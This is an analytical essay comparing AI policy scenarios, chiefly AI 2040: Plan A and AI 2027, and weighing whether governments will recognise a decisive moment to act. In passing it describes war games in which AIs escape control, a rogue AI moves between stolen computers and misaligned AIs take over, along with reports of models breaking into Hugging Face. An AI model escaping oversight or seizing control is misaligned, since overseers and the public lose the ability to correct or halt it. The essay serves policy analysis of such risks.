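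None of the plans relies on a company stopping on its own. AI 2040 does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to "unilaterally slow down to reduce existential risk". AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on both: OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and slows down without any agreement. On this point the AI Futures Project has moved close to Harms's position. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run in November is a small exception, but it is far shorter than AI 2040 considers necessary for safety.

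### A clear moment by assumption

A president would need a reason to choose Plan A over the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that events are getting out of control. The phrase refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Analysts in the story still warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so the president proposes joint rules and China accepts.

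Alexander acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. AI 2040: Plan A therefore concentrates on explaining China's decision. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently worry little about losing control of AI and believe time is on their side, and that they will probably refuse a deal as long as they hold both views. They might change their minds after more incidents, or once they realise that America's larger supply of chips will keep it ahead, since expecting to lose the race would give them good reason to accept an enforced tie.

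The American decision is clear in all three senses. The evidence convinces the government, the election provides a date and a list of options, and the candidates argue publicly about the stakes. The real pause debate of 2026 had no such date. Elections do force politicians to take positions, so this part of the story is plausible.

*AI 2040* is weaker on evidence. Harms expected leaders to learn to ignore repeated alarms, but in *AI 2040* they learn to act on them, and neither story can establish which is right. The same reader of the launch post doubted that a presidential candidate would connect AI safety with China, because most politicians treat them as separate issues. A government must already accept much of the AI safety community's view of the problem before the flowchart applies.

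Kokotajlo's best evidence that governments can change quickly comes from the Trump administration. It had treated licensing AI models as a terrible idea, then ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get past its safeguards. This shows that officials can reverse themselves quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, which would be a much bigger concession.

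The project's own war games suggest that such reversals often come too late. It had run about 100 games by July 2026. In a minority of them, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut down their data centres, often because an AI had escaped. By then it was usually too late to regain control. In three or four games, most of the world's AI was shut down under an agreement, but a small secret government project was still running and a rogue AI was moving between stolen computers. Those games ran out of time before the situation was resolved.

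About ten games began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. They test how the plan would work once two governments want it, but not whether governments would come to want it in time.

The date of the deal is also a problem. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he saw a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so by his own median the deal comes after the event it is supposed to prevent. AI 2040: Plan A uses 2030 as the year superintelligence would otherwise arrive, partly because that was Larsen's median and partly because the team had already written a scenario for 2027. The project has since moved its forecasts earlier. Someone who prepared only for a presidential decision in 2029 could miss the period that matters.

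Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but the race continues. He would rather have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match the rules, because China would take the offer more seriously and the regulations would already be reducing the risk if negotiations dragged on or an AI company made a breakthrough. In this version, the United States makes its first serious choice before negotiations begin, and the summit with China is one step in a longer process.

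### What happens after the choice

A president can choose Plan A in a day, but carrying it out takes more than ten years and thousands of smaller decisions. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials of the two hostile countries stayed in constant contact about who would do what. He pictures more than a treaty signed by two leaders, with hundreds of people on each side talking to one another all the time.

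There would be no global regulator. Each country would supervise its own companies, and the others would watch and object. At first they would settle disputes case by case, through bargaining and threats. The same training run might seem acceptable to one government and alarming to another.

The authors think Plan A would most likely fail through one of these ordinary approvals. A national regulator would examine a dangerous AI, wrongly conclude that it was safe, and let a company build or deploy it. Kokotajlo thinks this is most likely in the early years, before regulators have much experience. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

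Ambiguous evidence and small approvals would remain a problem even after a branch as decisive as the deal in Plan A. But the deal would make them easier to handle, because outside scientists could study how each AI was trained and a regulator could take another six months without losing a race. The committee in AI 2027 has neither advantage.

One of the war games shows what can go wrong if a government makes the large choice but neglects the smaller ones. The players restricted computing power but did not require companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so after several years researchers had learned little about aligning them. A new administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of outcome happening about twice.

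### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040* is written as a story partly to test its own advice, using a method its authors had described in October 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. That paper recommends that anyone who proposes a policy try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interests. If no such story seems possible, that is a serious warning about the policy.

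One of the project's examples is a law making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. The writer puts the law into the world of AI 2027 and follows events to the point where OpenBrain must either risk losing control of Agent-4 or give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects either danger, because a company that loses control of a superintelligence will never face a court. The law may have discouraged some risky products earlier, but it does not solve the problem.

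The project accepts that the result depends on the story. Liability could work well against criminals who misuse AI, since courts would still exist afterwards, and it could be a useful part of a larger package. But the example shows that the method favours policies designed for moments like the committee's decision, because that is when it tests the law. Before the hospital deaths in Veld's scenario, a strict liability law might have made NeuroMorph test its AI for longer, in which case the same policy would have passed the project's test.

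Scrutiny has clearly improved the project's own plan. While drafting the 2029 branch of *AI 2040*, the authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. They then noticed that neither country could reliably check the other, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it, and began to treat this work as a priority in the real world.

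A policy that passes scrutiny still needs other support. The project compares scrutiny to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which helps rule out bad bids but isn't enough to earn the firm a contract. It also warns that people tend to overestimate how likely something is once they have imagined it in detail. To counter this, it recommends writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and preferring policies that work in most of them.

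### Scenarios without a recommended path

CFG started with that variety. It consulted experts, identified the main uncertainties and combined them systematically into five scenarios. Each has two possible endings, making ten in all. CFG's *The future of AI* advises policymakers to test a policy against the whole range and look for one that is resilient.

CFG's five scenarios have ten endings, most of which do not depend on the same decision, so it is harder to plan for one decisive vote. A policy that helps only when two superpowers are racing towards superintelligence will look poor in a scenario where AI has stalled. But a busy official may treat the five scenarios as equally likely, or remember none of them well. CFG also gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so its scenarios are not fully independent of those projects.

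The UK Government Office for Science went further in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. It described five possible worlds, including one in which AI disappoints its users and investors, and left new UK government policy out of all of them. Officials are supposed to add the policy themselves, and can test a proposal by asking whether it would help, do nothing or cause harm in each world.

In that design, the reader supplies the decision point. Suppose officials are considering a duty to report serious AI incidents. In a world where AI progress disappoints, it would produce some paperwork and few reports. In a world with capable and unpredictable AIs, it could give ministers months of warning. A plan to negotiate a shutdown with China might be worth more in the second world and nothing in the first. Officials can use the comparison to see how much each policy's value depends on which world they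 are in, but not to find out which one it is.

Leaving policy out also makes the worlds less realistic the longer they run, because real governments respond to events. A story like *AI 2040* can follow a policy through several rounds of reaction, such as a rival hiding chips or a company moving abroad. Officials could use both approaches, first comparing policies across several worlds and then writing out in detail how the best one might fail.

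### The case against waiting for a late choice

Branching stories may direct readers' attention to the wrong time. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, made this complaint within weeks of AI 2027's publication. In a post quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang asked why the scenario did not draw attention to "points of leverage for human agency" if its authors hoped to avoid its ending. Someone already working in AI would learn from it what might happen but little about what to do.

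Huang also objected that human extinction or a flourishing future depended on whether the committee voted 6–4 or 4–6. Huang considered this an oddly "neat" view of power and a bleak message for everyone not on the committee. The podcast's host suggested a simple improvement, which was to name, at each critical point, the action by a company or government that would have changed what followed.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang at the time that the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later, and that people would understand them better once they had seen where events were heading. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and asked why the team had not published the forecast and recommendations together. The recommendations came out 15 months later.

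*AI 2040* largely answers this complaint, because it describes many actions governments could take. But it places most of the important ones in 2029 or later. Kokotajlo himself says little that matters happens before then, so a civil servant reading it in 2026 could still conclude that the important work begins with the next president.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Drastic measures such as restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers could make society more fragile, since a single failure or abuse of power would then affect everyone. If AI turns out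 to be a normal technology, such measures would do damage for no benefit.

On this view, preparing for a single momentous choice is a mistake, whether or not the choice would be clear. Banks, hospitals and software companies would reduce the danger by strengthening their own defences, which would not require a president to recognise the right month to act.

The AI Futures Project responds that resilience takes time to build, and an intelligence explosion might not allow enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if humanity succeeds at all, it will be by muddling through, but that people muddle through better when they have made plans. He told Lawfare that anyone who favours muddling through should write down what it would look like, and suggested that it might look like AI 2027. Alexander makes the related point that governments that want to respond to problems as they arise still need to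 know what they are aiming for.

Plan A uses much of the resilience argument. It spreads AI across many companies and countries, and it relies on stronger defences against terrorists who use AI. The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will become dangerous. Defences that improve over ten years help a lot if AI takes that long to become dangerous, but very little if it takes one year.

Kokotajlo gives another reason to describe drastic options before anyone is likely to adopt them. Governments keep changing their minds about which policies are thinkable, and discussing an option may help make it thinkable. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. This fits Huang's belief that forecasts shape the future, but is hard to reconcile with the modest influence Kokotajlo had claimed for *AI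 2027*.

### When a late measure is worth more

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a planner can carry out only one of two measures. The late measure, such as a draft treaty for a president to propose, prevents disaster 40% of the time, but only if a recognisable decision point occurs. The early measure, such as stronger outside checks on AI companies, prevents disaster 15% of the time whether or not one occurs.

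If the probability of a recognisable juncture is *p*, the late measure succeeds with probability 0.4*p*. It is the better choice only if

0.4*p* > 0.15, so *p* > 0.375.

The planner should therefore choose the draft treaty only if the probability of such a juncture is above 37.5%. The treaty prevents disaster 24% of the time if that probability is 60%, but only 8% of the time if it is 20%, which is about half as often as the early measure.

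A juncture counts only if people can recognise it while they can still act. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some president will face a decisive choice and, if so, a 50% chance that they will recognise it in time. The relevant probability is then 30%, and the early measure is the better option. The sudden shutdowns in the AI Futures Project's war games would mostly not count, because players recognised the danger too late.

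The probability of a juncture should be higher than the authors' 5 to 20% for Plan A, because a president could face a clear choice and pick Plan C. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Lawfare's host, Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A rose from 15% to 18% and his estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. Those figures suggest he thought governments had become more likely to make some deliberate choice, though not necessarily the one he recommends.

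The threshold also depends on how well the two measures work. Someone who thinks outside checks would do little against a superintelligence, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's position, might give the early measure a 5% chance of success. That lowers the threshold to 12.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect more from early measures and less from a treaty, so their threshold would be much higher. Two planners who agree on how likely a clear juncture is could therefore still prepare for it to very different degrees.

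In practice, planners can often take both measures, and early measures can make the late choice easier to see. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recognisable decision point and the two measures succeed or fail independently. Together they prevent disaster about 25% of the time. If outside checks also reveal problems sooner and raise the chance of a recognisable decision point to 45%, the two measures prevent disaster about 30% of the time. A planner who judges the early measure only by its direct effect would miss this gain.

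### Measures that help in either case

Some measures are useful whether AI development reaches a decisive moment or changes through many small steps. They would have helped the committee in AI 2027, and they would also help a regulator if no such committee ever met.

| Measure | If a decision juncture comes | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report incidents and internal use of AI | The people deciding do not depend on one company's account | Regulators can see how much authority AIs have gained |
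| Whistleblower protection | Researchers can take a memo to officials without leaking it | Staff can report an approval that broke the rules |
| Triggers agreed in advance | The debate starts with an agreed response | Someone has to review the small steps together |
| The ability to halt | A vote to stop has an effect | Operators can contain an accident |

The two camps agree more on the first two than their wider dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. Kokotajlo also wants the US government to protect whistleblowers soon. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were worthwhile.

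Kokotajlo's near-term list also includes tracking AI chips, hiring experts who can evaluate models, and limiting how much computing power companies use for research. The 80,000 Hours summary gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving 20% for research. A limit like that would slow an intelligence explosion even if nobody recognised that it had begun.

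A vote to stop also requires the ability to halt, which is easy to overlook. Kokotajlo says the United States and China could in principle stop today by sending people into each other's data centres to feel whether the chips were cold, but this would also shut down every service that customers use. With the right equipment, inspectors could block large training runs while the rest of the data centre kept running. He estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

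A government that waited for a crisis would need 6 to 18 months to get such a system working, but the committee in AI 2027 has only a few weeks. If new data centres already had the equipment, a president could order a halt while the evidence was still uncertain, knowing the halt would be fairly easy to reverse. The idea has some support inside the industry. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

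A president who could switch off any company's AI might use that threat against political opponents. To guard against this, Kokotajlo proposes making training public, so that courts, journalists and other countries could see whether a government was punishing one company for something it allowed another to do. That would help people notice abuse, but someone would still need the power to stop it.

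Triggers most directly address the worry that no decisive moment will arrive. Companies and governments can create such a moment by agreeing in advance that a certain event will force a review or a pause. Anthropic's experience with thresholds shows how easily a trigger can fail when the condition is hard to measure and the company can rewrite it. A more reliable trigger would depend on something outsiders can measure, such as the share of research computing that AIs direct without human approval. It would also specify what happens when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met, and require someone outside the company to approve any change to the trigger.

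Even a good trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. Suppose three alarms out of four are false. The trigger is still worth having if responding to each false alarm does less than a third of the harm that responding to the real one prevents. A two-week hold on using a new model for research could easily pass that test. Destroying every new data centre in Mongolia and Canada would require far more reliable evidence. A government should therefore attach its mildest responses to its most sensitive triggers.
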